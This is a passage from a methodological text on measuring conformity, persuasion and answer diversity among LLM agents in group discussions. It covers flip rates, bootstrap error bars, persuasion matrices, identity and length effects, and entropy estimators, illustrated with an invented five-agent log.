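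Immediate agreement happens before any discussion, so its decline at higher temperature only means that independent answers differed more often, which gives delayed agreement more opportunities to occur. These results therefore don't show that higher temperature makes agents resist their peers. To test that, a study would have to report how many of the initial disagreements the agents resolved at each temperature. Accuracy changed little, with a slight drop in two models and no detectable drop in the other four.

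### When there is too little disagreement to study

A discussion can change an agent's answer to a peer's only if somebody disagrees. With low randomness, copies of one model often agree from the start. Hao and colleagues gave several models the same 4,900 questions, with five agents per model:

| Model | Questions with disagreement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,048 | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 6.9% |
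| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67 | 1.4% |

Llama-3-8B was dropped because 67 questions were too few. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was kept, but its results are much less precise. The 95% interval for the corrective share of its harmful and corrective flips from strict conformity is about 26 points wide, compared with about 7 for GPT-4o.

The models' strict conformity rates also cover different questions, because each rate leaves out the questions where all of that model's agents agreed. Strict conformity was about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 29% for GPT-4o. As a share of all 24,500 agent-question pairs, including those where everyone agreed, conformity was 0.6% and 3.9%. A report should give both rates, because the first describes how agents react to disagreement and the second also reflects how often disagreement arises.

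Temperature affects the selection in the same way. The invented question with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would enter the set of disputed questions in 92% of runs at temperature 1 but in 14% at temperature 0.2. If each temperature has its own disputed set, a difference in flip rates may come from the questions rather than the agents. Comparing temperatures on one fixed list of questions avoids this.

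Researchers can get more disagreement in several ways, each with a drawback. A higher temperature raises instability, and mixing different models changes what the study is about. Scripted peers can disagree on every question, but they don't show how often real peers would. Laustsen and colleagues ask each question ten times and pair up replies with opposite labels, reusing replies when one label is rare. This still requires the model's label to vary between repeats. On the sarcasm task, Qwen2.5-7B gave both labels for only 0.4% of texts, compared with 58.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. Two copies of the Qwen model could therefore disagree on almost none of the texts.

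### How many repeats are enough

For one agent on one question, an observed rate $p$ over $M$ independent repeats has the standard error

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}.$$

With ten repeats and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 15.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±31 points. Narrowing it to ±10 points takes about 100 repeats.

The formula also settles the two imagined cases for A. If A answers S in nine of twenty solo calls and ten of twenty calls with stances, the difference is 5 points, with a standard error of

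$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times0.55}{20}+\frac{0.50\times0.50}{20}}\approx 0.158.$$

The interval is again about ±31 points, so the data show no clear effect. With counts of one and fifteen out of twenty, the difference is 70 points and the interval is about ±21 points. Twenty calls per condition are therefore enough to detect a large shift in one agent, but not a small shift.

Most studies want an average over many questions, and for that purpose extra repeats soon stop helping. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the true flip probability between questions, and $w$ the average of $p(1-p)$ within questions. With $K$ questions, one agent on each and $M$ repeats,

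$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\left(\sigma^2+\frac{w}{M}\right)}.$$

Suppose the agent never flips on half of the questions and flips in 50% of runs on the other half. Then $\sigma^2=0.0625$ and $w=0.125$.

| Questions | Repeats | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

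With a fixed total of 1,000 runs, using more questions gives a more precise average than repeating each question more times. But a single run can't show how much the result varies between runs. A reasonable minimum is five complete runs for an average over hundreds of questions, and twenty calls per condition for a claim about one agent on one question.

A complete run starts again from Round 0. Continuing from saved Round 0 answers takes less compute and is useful for comparing conditions, but it leaves out the variation in which models disagreed at the start.

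Repeated runs matter most when a discussion can end in more than one way. De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents 25 times from each starting split. With one model and one pair of opposing opinions, groups that started from the same split sometimes ended nearly unanimous for one side and sometimes for the other. A single run would have looked like a firm consensus, and the average over runs would not have described any of these groups.

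### Resampling whole questions

Five agents answering one question don't provide five independent observations. They face the same difficulty, and after Round 0 they also read one another's replies. Repeated runs of the question are related too. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) warns against pooling all repeated answers as if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites this warning and gives a formula for the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance:

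$$\text{DEFF}=1+\rho(\bar n-1)$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average number of observations per group and $\rho$ is the correlation within groups. If five agents always behave alike, $\rho$ is 1 and the variance is five times as large as it seems.

The data from Hao and colleagues give a more typical design effect. Their interval for the strict conformity rate of 29.3% is 27.5% to 31.2%, which allows for grouping by question. Treating their 3,277 stable pairs as independent would give a narrower interval of about 27.7% to 30.9%. The difference implies a design effect of about 1.4, so the pairs carry roughly as much information as 2,300 independent ones.

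They obtained this interval with a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The procedure for discussions is:

1. Draw as many questions as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every agent, round, repeat and condition that belongs to each drawn question.
3. Recompute the rate, including its denominator.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

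Hao and colleagues used 20,000 repetitions. The Python library described in *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole groups.

Single agents are the wrong unit for calculating error bars, as the invented log illustrates. Its harmful flip rate is 3/5, but all three harmful flips come from Question 1, where every initially correct agent gave up the right answer. Resampling the two questions gives a rate of 100% if Question 1 is drawn twice, 0% if Question 2 is drawn twice, and 60% if each is drawn once. The standard error is 22 points if the five agents are treated as independent, but 36 points if questions are resampled. Two questions are far too few for either estimate to be reliable, but the 22-point figure is clearly too small.

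Keeping both conditions of a question together also makes comparisons more precise. Hao and colleagues found a difference of 7.9 points between asking models to answer again and asking them to reconsider, with an interval of 4.4 to 11.6. The interval would have been about 25% wider if the two conditions had used unrelated questions, because it would also have included differences in question difficulty.

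A statistical model can also account for repeated measurements of the same item. Borchers and colleagues gave each text segment its own baseline in their regression, so a segment on which agents rarely agreed didn't count as new evidence each time it appeared.

All of these methods are limited by the number of groups. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran 50 independent sessions on each of 20 topics at temperature 0.7, which gave 1,000 research proposals per setting. That is plenty for describing those 20 topics, but for a claim about research topics in general, the sample is only 20 groups. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual grouped standard errors need about 50 groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. In its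 tests with grouped questions, a Bayesian model that included the grouping worked best.

The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty in small samples. If none of 30 questions contains a harmful flip, every resample also contains none, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But if harmful flips occurred on 9.5% of questions, a sample of 30 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the data can't rule out a rate that high.

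### Counting related models once

Six Qwen models are also not six independent tests of a claim about language models in general, because models from one developer often share training data and methods. De Marzo and colleagues found that models' biases toward particular opinions were more alike within a family than across families.

Li and colleagues examined whether models that often gave in to counterarguments also belonged to groups that often lost correct majorities. Their 14 models came from seven families, and six were Qwen models. The rank correlation, adjusted for initial accuracy, was 0.727 across the 14 models (p = 0.005). When the results were averaged by family, the correlation was about as strong, at 0.767, but the evidence for it was much weaker (p = 0.088).

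Family averages can hide large differences between models. The six Qwen models lost between 5.1% and 47.6% of their correct majorities, and their mean of 25.1% describes few of them well. It therefore makes sense to publish each model's result and use the family averages only for the general test. Grouping models into families also requires judgment. Of the six models that Borchers and colleagues tested, one is Mistral's own and another, OpenHermes, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, so the six families suggested by the models' names are at most five by origin.

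## Measuring which agent persuades which

The invented log doesn't contain enough information to determine which agent persuaded which. It records the answers an agent had seen before changing its own, and every flip ends on an answer that at least one peer had just given, but usually several peers had given the same one.

### Splitting the credit for a flip

A simple method divides the credit for each flip equally among the peers who held the adopted answer in the previous round.

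| Flip | Peers who held the new answer | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, Round 1: B, P to Q | D | 1 |
| Question 1, Round 1: E, R to Q | D | 1 |
| Question 1, Round 2: A, P to Q | B, D, E | 1/3 each |
| Question 1, Round 3: C, P to Q | A, B, D, E | 1/4 each |
| Question 2, Round 1: A, T to S | B, D | 1/2 each |
| Question 2, Round 2: C, T to S | A, B, D | 1/3 each |

D receives 3.42 of the six points, B receives 1.42, A and E receive 0.58 each, and C receives nothing.

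D gets by far the most credit for persuasion because it is the only agent that began both questions with the answer that later spread. Any agent in that position would have received the same credit, whatever it wrote. On Question 2, B and D both answered S in every round, so a rule that uses only the answers must give them equal credit for that question, even if D's argument persuaded A and C and B's had no effect. C gets zero because by the time it gave up the losing answer, no other agent was going to change its answer.

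Dividing an agent's credited flips by the number of times its answer reached a disagreeing peer helps a little, because it corrects for how often the agent had anyone to persuade. D's answer reached a disagreeing peer 13 times over the two questions, and the peer adopted it six times (46%). The figures are 4 of 11 for B, 2 of 11 for A, 2 of 16 for E and 0 of 15 for C. However, all the peers who share an answer still get credit for the same flip, and some of that credit may not belong to any peer. D gets a full point for E's move away from R, although E also gave up R in the invented no-peer control.

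The agents' messages are also a poor measure of persuasion. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes simulated social networks in which one or two agents were told to persuade the others. The experimenters tracked each agent's position with a separate question after every round. Many positions moved substantially, but only 0.18% of the messages from the agents on the receiving end openly reversed a position.

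### Measuring one pair at a time

To find out what one agent does to another, an experimenter has to control who sees what. Laustsen and colleagues do this with one receiver and one sender. (They call the receiver a "judge", though it doesn't score anything.) The task is to give a text one of two labels, and the procedure is:

1. Both models label the text alone, ten times each, with a short explanation.
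2. The experimenters pair replies so that the receiver's label and the sender's label disagree.
3. The receiver gets its own earlier label and explanation together with the sender's, and labels the text again. This also happens ten times.
4. The experimenters compare how often the receiver gives the sender's label before and after.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 in the opposite direction, if both models gave both labels in step 1.

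For text $i$ and a label $y$ that the sender supports, the shift is

$$\Delta^{y}(i)=p^{y}_{\text{after}}(i)-p^{y}_{\text{alone}}(i).$$

The *influence score* for the text is the sum of the positive shifts in the two directions. Negative shifts go into a separate *backfire score*, because otherwise a receiver that moved toward the sender on some texts and away on others would seem to have barely moved.

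Suppose a receiver labels a sentence sarcastic in three of ten solo replies and literal in seven. After seeing the sender argue for "sarcastic", it chooses that label eight times out of ten, a shift of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. After seeing the sender argue for "literal", it chooses that label nine times out of ten, a shift of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The influence score is the sum of these shifts, 0.7. The maximum score is always 1, because the largest possible shifts (here 0.7 and 0.3) add up to 1. If the receiver had chosen "literal" only five times in the second case, that shift would be −0.2, and the sentence would have an influence score of 0.5 and a backfire score of −0.2.

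Sometimes the sender always gives the same label. If that label is "sarcastic", the experiment can test only the first direction, where the maximum score is 0.7. Laustsen and colleagues rescale such scores to the full range. Dividing by the maximum would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.71.

Texts then fall into seven *match cases*, according to which labels each model gave when alone. For example, in one case the receiver always says "literal" and the sender always says "sarcastic", while in another each model gives both labels. The score for a pair of models is the unweighted average of its match-case averages. If only two cases occur, one averaging 0.7 over 40 texts and the other 0.3 over 400, the pair scores 0.5, whereas an average over all texts would be 0.34.

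Equal weighting stops the most common case from dominating, but the resulting score doesn't describe a typical disagreement. In the test of GPT-OSS-20B's influence over Qwen2.5-72B on sarcasm, one case with 110 texts scored 0.79 and counted as much as another with 7,000 texts that scored 0.14. The pair's score is 0.53, whereas weighting the cases by their number of texts would give roughly 0.4.

Testing both directions matters because models are biased toward certain labels. On sarcasm texts that Llama-3.3-70B had always given the label it uses less, an opposing GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.90. In the reverse direction, it scored 0.25. A test in only one direction would have made GPT-OSS-20B seem either very persuasive or not very persuasive, depending on which label it held. D's credit in the log has the same problem.

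### What the matrix shows

Laustsen and colleagues tested seven open models on three tasks: sentiment, yes/no questions of common sense, and sarcasm. The data sets contain 238,682 texts in all. The four largest models met in every combination, while smaller ones met only the large model of their own family. The scores for one task form a *persuasion matrix*, with a row for each sender and a column for each receiver. This one, for sarcasm, averages the match-case scores they published:

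| Sender | Gemma-3-27B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Susceptibility | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.40 | |

A model's *persuasiveness* is the average of its row, and its *susceptibility* is the average of its column. Over all three tasks, susceptibility varied more than persuasiveness (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10), so which model was listening mattered more than which was speaking. The averages don't show differences between pairs. For example, Qwen moved Llama by 0.53, but Llama moved Qwen by only 0.13.

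Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found a similar pattern with a simpler measure, the share of cases in which a receiver adopts the answer a sender argues for. They tested seven models, three of them both with and without visible reasoning. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but a sender's ability had little effect on how persuasive it was.

A model can answer consistently on its own and still be easily influenced. Gemma-3-27B gave 97.9% of the sarcasm texts the same label in all ten solo replies, but was the most susceptible model on that task. GPT-OSS-20B, whose labels varied on more than half of the texts, was the least susceptible. More certain models tended to be more susceptible (rank correlation 0.61, p = 0.036), although this seems to rest on only four models, each counted once per task. On a task as hard as sarcasm, repeated labels may reflect a model's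 default tendency rather than good grounds for the label. Huang and Zhang found larger effects where a model was uncertain, which is compatible with this result because they compared scenarios within one model, while this correlation compares different models.

Pairs of identical models (the diagonal) need separate treatment, because copies of a model can disagree only about texts on which that model's answers vary. GPT-OSS-20B followed its own copies (0.67) much more than it followed other models (0.11 to 0.19). This restriction alone doesn't explain the gap, since the other models' scores were still only 0.14 to 0.21 on texts where both models' answers varied. In pairs from the same family, larger models were more persuasive on average, but this advantage disappeared when pairs of identical models were excluded.

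A susceptibility score is based on an agent's answers and may not predict its later behavior well. *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) found no reliable relationship between how readily agents changed their stance and how much the persuasion altered their later coding and web research (p-values from 0.083 to 0.854).

### The receiver's own earlier answer

Llama's influence on Qwen, at 0.13, is one of the smallest scores in the matrix. Laustsen and colleagues reran this pair on sarcasm. The score rose to 0.76 when they didn't show Qwen its own earlier reply, and to 0.53 when they removed both models' explanations but kept the labels. Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53 when Llama didn't see its own earlier reply and fell to 0.45 without the explanations.

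So Qwen's apparent resistance depended on having its earlier reply in the prompt. This makes it hard to compare matrices from different studies. Zhao and colleagues' prompt doesn't repeat the receiver's earlier answer, and this evidence suggests that the omission could raise some receivers' scores a lot and leave others unchanged.

Laustsen and colleagues found backfire in about 15% of interactions on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment, and Qwen2.5-72B had the strongest backfire scores on all three. They interpret backfire as a model reinforcing its judgment when it meets an opposing one, but the calculation can also produce backfire when the receiver doesn't react to the sender at all. Suppose a receiver says "sarcastic" in six of ten solo replies. The second prompt shows it one of its four "literal" replies along with a sender who says "sarcastic". If the receiver simply repeats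 the reply it is shown every time, its shift is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which counts as backfire.

The data fit this explanation fairly well. When Qwen's context no longer included its earlier reply, its backfire score with Llama went from −0.58 to −0.03. A no-peer control that includes the receiver's earlier reply would show whether the explanation is correct.

Such a control would also catch changes caused by the second prompt, which asks for a label without an explanation. Laustsen and colleagues checked pairs that agreed from the start and found that their labels hardly changed, as expected. Llama-3.1-8B was an exception. On sarcasm texts where it and its peer, Llama-3.3-70B, had both always given the less common label, it mostly abandoned that label, with a score of −0.83.

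### Length, speaking order and identity

GPT-OSS-20B was the most persuasive sender on sarcasm, and its explanations averaged 23 words, against 7 for Llama-3.3-70B. Laustsen and colleagues swapped the two models' replies, so that each receiver saw its own reply as the peer's and the peer's as its own. Llama's susceptibility fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and GPT-OSS's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. They conclude that both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's text, whether it was presented as their own or as the peer's. But that text was also the longer one in both conditions, so the test can't separate the effect of better reasoning from the effect of length.

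Zhao and colleagues tested length directly. Hunyuan-7B, a small Tencent model, argued for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. They kept Hunyuan's message and varied what went in the place of its visible reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens:

| In place of the reasoning | Qwen adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The original reasoning | 65.8% |
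| Empty padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding produced most of the gain that real reasoning did. The rate rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000. Content still mattered, because another model's reasoning did worse than no reasoning, perhaps because it clashed with the rest of the message. These results come from one pair of models, and the receiver had to reply with a single letter. Still, a ranking of senders by persuasiveness could partly be a ranking by length. A common word limit for explanations would reduce the problem, as would reporting scores for messages of similar length.

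Speaking order also changes the credit for a flip. D gets full credit for E's move to Q in Round 1 of the invented log, but if the agents had spoken in turn from A to E, E would have read B's new answer as well, and B and D would have shared the point. The simulations in *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* avoid this by showing all receiving agents a frozen copy of the network from the start of the round. In a discussion with turns, rotating the speaking order between runs at least stops the same agent from always going first. The order of peers within a prompt needs shuffling too, even if its effect is sometimes small. (The sender's temperature, by contrast, made almost no difference when Laustsen and colleagues varied it.)

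Prompts usually also state which earlier reply is the agent's own and which came from a peer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measure the effect of these labels. They look only at cases where an agent and its one peer disagreed in the previous round. *Conformity* is the share of cases in which the agent then gives the peer's answer, and *obstinacy* is the share in which it repeats its own. (This conformity includes changes that would have happened without a peer, unlike the strict conformity that Hao and colleagues measure.) In their mathematical model of an agent,

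$$\text{conformity}-\text{obstinacy}=\frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}}-\alpha_{\text{own}})+(w_{\text{peer}}-w_{\text{own}})}{\text{total}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the support the agent already gave each of the two answers, $w$ is the weight it gives a reply because of its label, and the total is the agent's combined support for all answers after the exchange. Removing the labels makes the two weights equal, so the second bracket disappears. The *Identity Bias Coefficient* is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. A positive value means the agent favors replies labelled as a peer's.

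For Qwen2.5-32B on general-knowledge questions, the gap was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without them, which gives a coefficient of 0.584. Nearly all of the tendency to follow the peer came from the labels. The gap without labels also serves as a check on the method when both agents are copies of one model. Neither answer should then have an advantage on average, so the gap should be close to zero, as it was here. With different models the check doesn't apply, and a model might recognize its own style even without a label.

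Choi and colleagues found that favoring the peer was much more common than favoring oneself, though Mistral-7B favored itself on school arithmetic. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, however, all three models were more likely to choose an answer when it carried their own label. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the model and the prompt. Experiments about the content of arguments should therefore remove the labels, while experiments meant to predict how a particular system will behave should keep the labels exactly as they are in that system.

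### Estimating influence in other ways

Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, also builds a matrix of model pairs, with a "convincer" as sender and a "skeptic" as receiver. The score for a pair is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the skeptic's distribution of answers before and after the argument. Writing $P$ and $Q$ for the two distributions and $M$ for their average,

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}.$$

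The divergence works for any number of answers, whereas the influence score described above needs exactly two. However, it measures how far the receiver moved but not in which direction. A receiver that starts at 50% for each of two answers scores 0.07 bits whether it moves to 80% for the sender's answer or to 80% for the other one. The divergence also can't be negative, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. If a receiver stays at exactly 50% and gives ten replies before and ten after, its expected score is still about 0.04 bits. A matrix of divergences therefore needs a no-peer control and a record of the direction of each shift.

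Controlled pairs don't show what happens in a discussion among many agents, where exposure varies by itself. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* estimates influence there by regression. The networks had 18 to 42 agents and ran for ten rounds, with four models and 55 policy statements. The equation is

$$\Delta b_{i,t}=\alpha+\sum_c\beta_c\,x_{i,t,c}+\epsilon_{i,t},$$

where $\Delta b_{i,t}$ is the change in agent $i$'s position in round $t$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $x_{i,t,c}$ counts the messages that reached it through channel $c$. One channel is a message straight from a persuader. Another is the persuader's position passed on by an ordinary agent.

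When two persuaders competed, each direct message from the persuader in favor was associated with a rise of 0.0025 to 0.0055, and each from the persuader against with a fall of 0.0037 to 0.0069. Over roughly 50 messages from each side, these add up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Relayed messages mostly had smaller coefficients. The exception was Gemini-2.5-Pro, where relayed messages against the position had about the same coefficient (−0.0053) as direct ones (−0.0050).

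With only one persuader, all the coefficients were close to zero and their signs were inconsistent, even though this was the setting in which most agents moved toward the persuader. With GPT-4o, 53.4% of agents moved toward the persuader's position and ended on its side. The coefficients were probably weak because the experimenters set each agent's starting position by its closeness to the persuader in the network. The agents best placed to hear from the persuader therefore already agreed with it and had little room to move. This problem supports the authors' description of their coefficients as associations rather than causal effects. Assigning starting positions at random would remove it.

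Agents can also move together because the whole group is drifting the same way. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (Savcisens, Dies and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by measuring how far an agent's neighbors follow its changes and subtracting how far randomly chosen agents appear to follow them. Subtracting a similar baseline from D would remove some of the credit an agent gets for holding an answer that was spreading anyway. In groups of 48 agents running on several models, persistent differences between agents explained only 5.75% of the variation in this score, and 2.95% when each agent's stated profession matched its model's specialty. But the agents saw only a summary of how many neighbors in each role agreed or disagreed, not their arguments, so writing persuasively could not raise an agent's score.

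### Whether pairs explain the group

Each entry in a persuasion matrix measures how much one sender persuades one receiver. In a discussion, an agent usually reads several peers at once, and adding up their individual scores can misstate their combined effect.

Gu, Cao and Zhu (2026), in *Same Contacts, Different Rooms*, tested this by changing how agents were grouped into meetings while keeping the number of times each pair met the same. Six agents argued for or against motions such as abolishing capital punishment under three schedules. The first used meetings of three, the second rearranged the trios, and the third merged some of the trios into meetings of five. After each agent read the arguments in a meeting, the experimenters measured its support for the motion from the probabilities of the two answers.

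If only pairwise contacts mattered, the three schedules would give the same result. But rearranging the trios changed the group's support by 2.59 percentage points (a root-mean-square average over six small models), and merging them into larger meetings changed it by 4.36 points. The larger meetings also consistently moved support toward the initial majority, by 1.72 points, but rearranging the trios did not.

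Gu and colleagues then tried to predict these changes from pairs. They measured how far each peer alone moved an agent on a *logit* scale, where 0 means 50% support and 4 means about 98%. Adding the separate effects usually predicted far too much change. In their estimates, four peers had only 1.16 to 1.28 times the influence of two, so each extra peer added less influence. When they weighted the effects to allow for this and calculated each meeting separately, the pairwise scores explained 76% of the effect of rearranging trios for the best-predicted model and 62% for another. For two of the six models, no rule predicted the results of the merged meetings noticeably better than assuming no change. The weighted rule predicted only 0.65 of the 1.72 points of movement toward the majority.

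Part of the difficulty is that averaging logits gives a different result from averaging probabilities. Suppose an agent's logit is 0 in one meeting and 4 in another, which correspond to 50% and 98% support. Its average support is 74%, but someone who knows only its total contacts would average the logits to 2 and predict 88%. The error is small when an agent responds similarly in all its meetings and large when its responses vary a lot, which is why a simple record of who met whom was adequate for some models but not for others. Because the experiment measured only single responses from fixed starting positions, it doesn't show where the groups would have ended up after several rounds.

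Influence can also weaken or grow slightly when it passes through another model. Zhao and colleagues had one model persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B directly in 54.2% of cases, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B stood between them. On matters of opinion, one chain did slightly better than direct persuasion, at 65.5% against 63.9%. In the invented log, B adopted Q after D had held it, and A adopted it after seeing both of them. We can't calculate how much of A's change is due to D by multiplying D's effect on B by B's effect on A.

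To study a particular flip, the experimenter can restore the saved discussion and vary which peers' messages the agent sees. Testing A's move to S on Question 2 would take four sets of runs: with neither B's nor D's message, with B's alone, with D's alone, and with both. Suppose A answers S in 10%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the runs, respectively. Each message alone adds 30 percentage points, but together they add 50. Splitting those 50 points equally would be reasonable because the two messages have the same effect. The original log would look the same if B's message alone had added nothing and D's alone had added 50.

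## Tracking the spread of answers across rounds

However agents influence one another, each round leaves the group with answers that are more or less spread out. *Answer entropy*, calculated earlier from a model's probabilities, can also measure this spread. With $p_k$ for the share of agents that give answer $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

The entropy is 0 bits when all agents agree, 1 when they split evenly between two answers and 2 when they split evenly among four. In Round 0 of Question 1 in the invented log, three agents answer P, one Q and one R, so the entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.37 bits. The table lists three related measures.

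| Question, round | Answers | Entropy (bits) | Effective number | Pairwise disagreement | Leading answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Round 0 | 3 P, 1 Q, 1 R | 1.37 | 2.59 | 70% | 60% (P) |
| 1, Round 1 | 3 Q, 2 P | 0.97 | 1.96 | 60% | 60% (Q) |
| 1, Round 2 | 4 Q, 1 P | 0.72 | 1.65 | 40% | 80% (Q) |
| 1, Round 3 | 5 Q | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% (Q) |
| 2, Round 0 | 3 T, 2 S | 0.97 | 1.96 | 60% | 60% (T) |
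| 2, Round 1 | 3 S, 2 T | 0.97 | 1.96 | 60% | 60% (S) |
| 2, Round 2 | 4 S, 1 T | 0.72 | 1.65 | 40% | 80% (S) |
| 2, Round 3 | 4 S, 1 T | 0.72 | 1.65 | 40% | 80% (S) |

Entropy falls on both questions, although the group moves away from the correct answer on Question 1 and toward it on Question 2. Between Rounds 0 and 1 of Question 2, entropy doesn't change, even though the majority switches from wrong to right. The formula uses only the number of agents giving each answer, so swapping S and T doesn't change the result. A fall in entropy is therefore hard to interpret without the flip rates.

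The size of the fall in entropy may not indicate whether an answer is correct either. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, studied a single model solving 300 grade-school arithmetic problems. After each step of its reasoning, the model completed the answer five times, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five answers. The total drop in entropy was almost unrelated to whether the final answer was correct (rank correlation −0.06), and was slightly larger on average when the answer was wrong. Of the solutions in which entropy never rose, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8% of the others. But entropy never rises on either question in the log, and one of them still ends with a wrong answer.

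### Choosing a measure

The *effective number* of answers, $2^H$, is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy $H$, so 1.37 bits corresponds to about 2.6 answers. It is easier to explain than bits, and it separates a three-against-two split (1.96) from a four-against-one split (1.65), while a plain count of distinct answers is two for both.

*Pairwise disagreement* is the share of pairs of agents whose answers differ. Five agents form ten pairs. In Round 0 of Question 1, only the three pairs formed by the three agents that answer P agree, so pairwise disagreement is 0.7. This measure suits comparisons between groups of different sizes, as explained below, and it extends to free text, where answers can differ by degree.

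The *leading answer's share* is the most useful of the four when the group decides by vote, because it shows how close the leading answer is to a majority or unanimity. It doesn't depend on how the other agents split. On Question 1, for example, it stays at 60% from Round 0 to Round 1, while entropy drops by 0.40 bits because no agent still answers R.

Entropy is the best choice when rare answers matter, but in a small group it changes in uneven steps. With five agents, it can take only seven different values. If the group is split three against two and one agent switches to the majority answer, entropy falls by 0.25 bits. When the last dissenter switches, it falls by 0.72 bits. A graph of entropy can therefore make agreement appear to speed up at the end, even though one agent switched each time.

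### Why small groups look too uniform

The five answers have an entropy of 1.37 bits, but entropy calculated from only five answers tends to underestimate how varied the model's answers are in general.

Suppose five agents draw their answers independently and uniformly from four options. The true entropy is 2 bits, but five answers can't split evenly over four options. The most even split is two, one, one and one, which has an entropy of 1.92 bits and occurs in 23% of groups. In the other 77%, at least one option is missing. The measured entropy averages 1.46 bits over all 1,024 possible outcomes.

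*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the measured entropy can't exceed the true entropy on average. It gives the main part of the error as $-(K-1)/(2N)$ for $K$ options and $N$ answers. This is in *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The formula predicts a shortfall of 0.43 bits here. The actual shortfall is 0.54 bits, because the smaller terms the formula leaves out still matter with only five answers.

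The shortfall also varies, so it doesn't cancel out in comparisons:

- With three agents instead of five, the average measured entropy in the same example is only 1.11 bits. A larger group would look more diverse even if its agents behaved in exactly the same way.
- If five agents choose between two options with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the true entropy is 0.47 bits and the measured average is 0.32. Comparing these agents with the uniform ones would show a gap of 1.15 bits instead of 1.53. The same problem affects comparisons between sampling temperatures, which change the true entropy directly.

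The best-known remedy is the Miller–Madow correction. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) gives it in nats, and in bits it is

$$\hat H_{\text{MM}}=\hat H+\frac{m-1}{2n\ln 2},$$

where $\hat H$ is the measured entropy, $n$ the number of agents and $m$ the number of different answers that they gave. With five agents, each answer beyond the first adds 0.14 bits. In the uniform example this raises the average from 1.46 to 1.76 bits, which closes about half of the gap.

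The correction works worse for individual groups. A group that splits two, one, one and one gets 2.35 bits, although the maximum for four options is 2. A unanimous group gets no correction, since $m$ is 1, although its agents may have agreed by luck. The last fall in entropy on Question 1 of the log is therefore larger with the correction (from 0.87 bits to 0) than without it (from 0.72 to 0). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) gives an error bound for Miller–Madow that applies only if there are at least 15 answers per option, or 60 agents for a four-option question.

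More recent estimators are designed to account for possible answers that don't appear in the sample. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) compared seven of them on simulated samples of ten, drawn from 72 distributions. Their own estimator had the lowest average error when there were more possible labels than samples. They note, however, that no estimator is unbiased in general, and that estimators with little bias can give results that vary a lot from sample to sample.

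One of the estimators in that comparison, by Chao and Shen, can be misleading with five agents. It uses the share of agents whose answer no one else gave to estimate how likely an unseen answer is. For Question 2 of the log, it gives 1.02 bits for the three-against-two split in Round 1 and 1.14 bits for the four-against-one split in Round 2. Measured diversity rises even though the group has moved closer to agreement, because the estimator treats the lone dissenter as a sign of further unseen answers.

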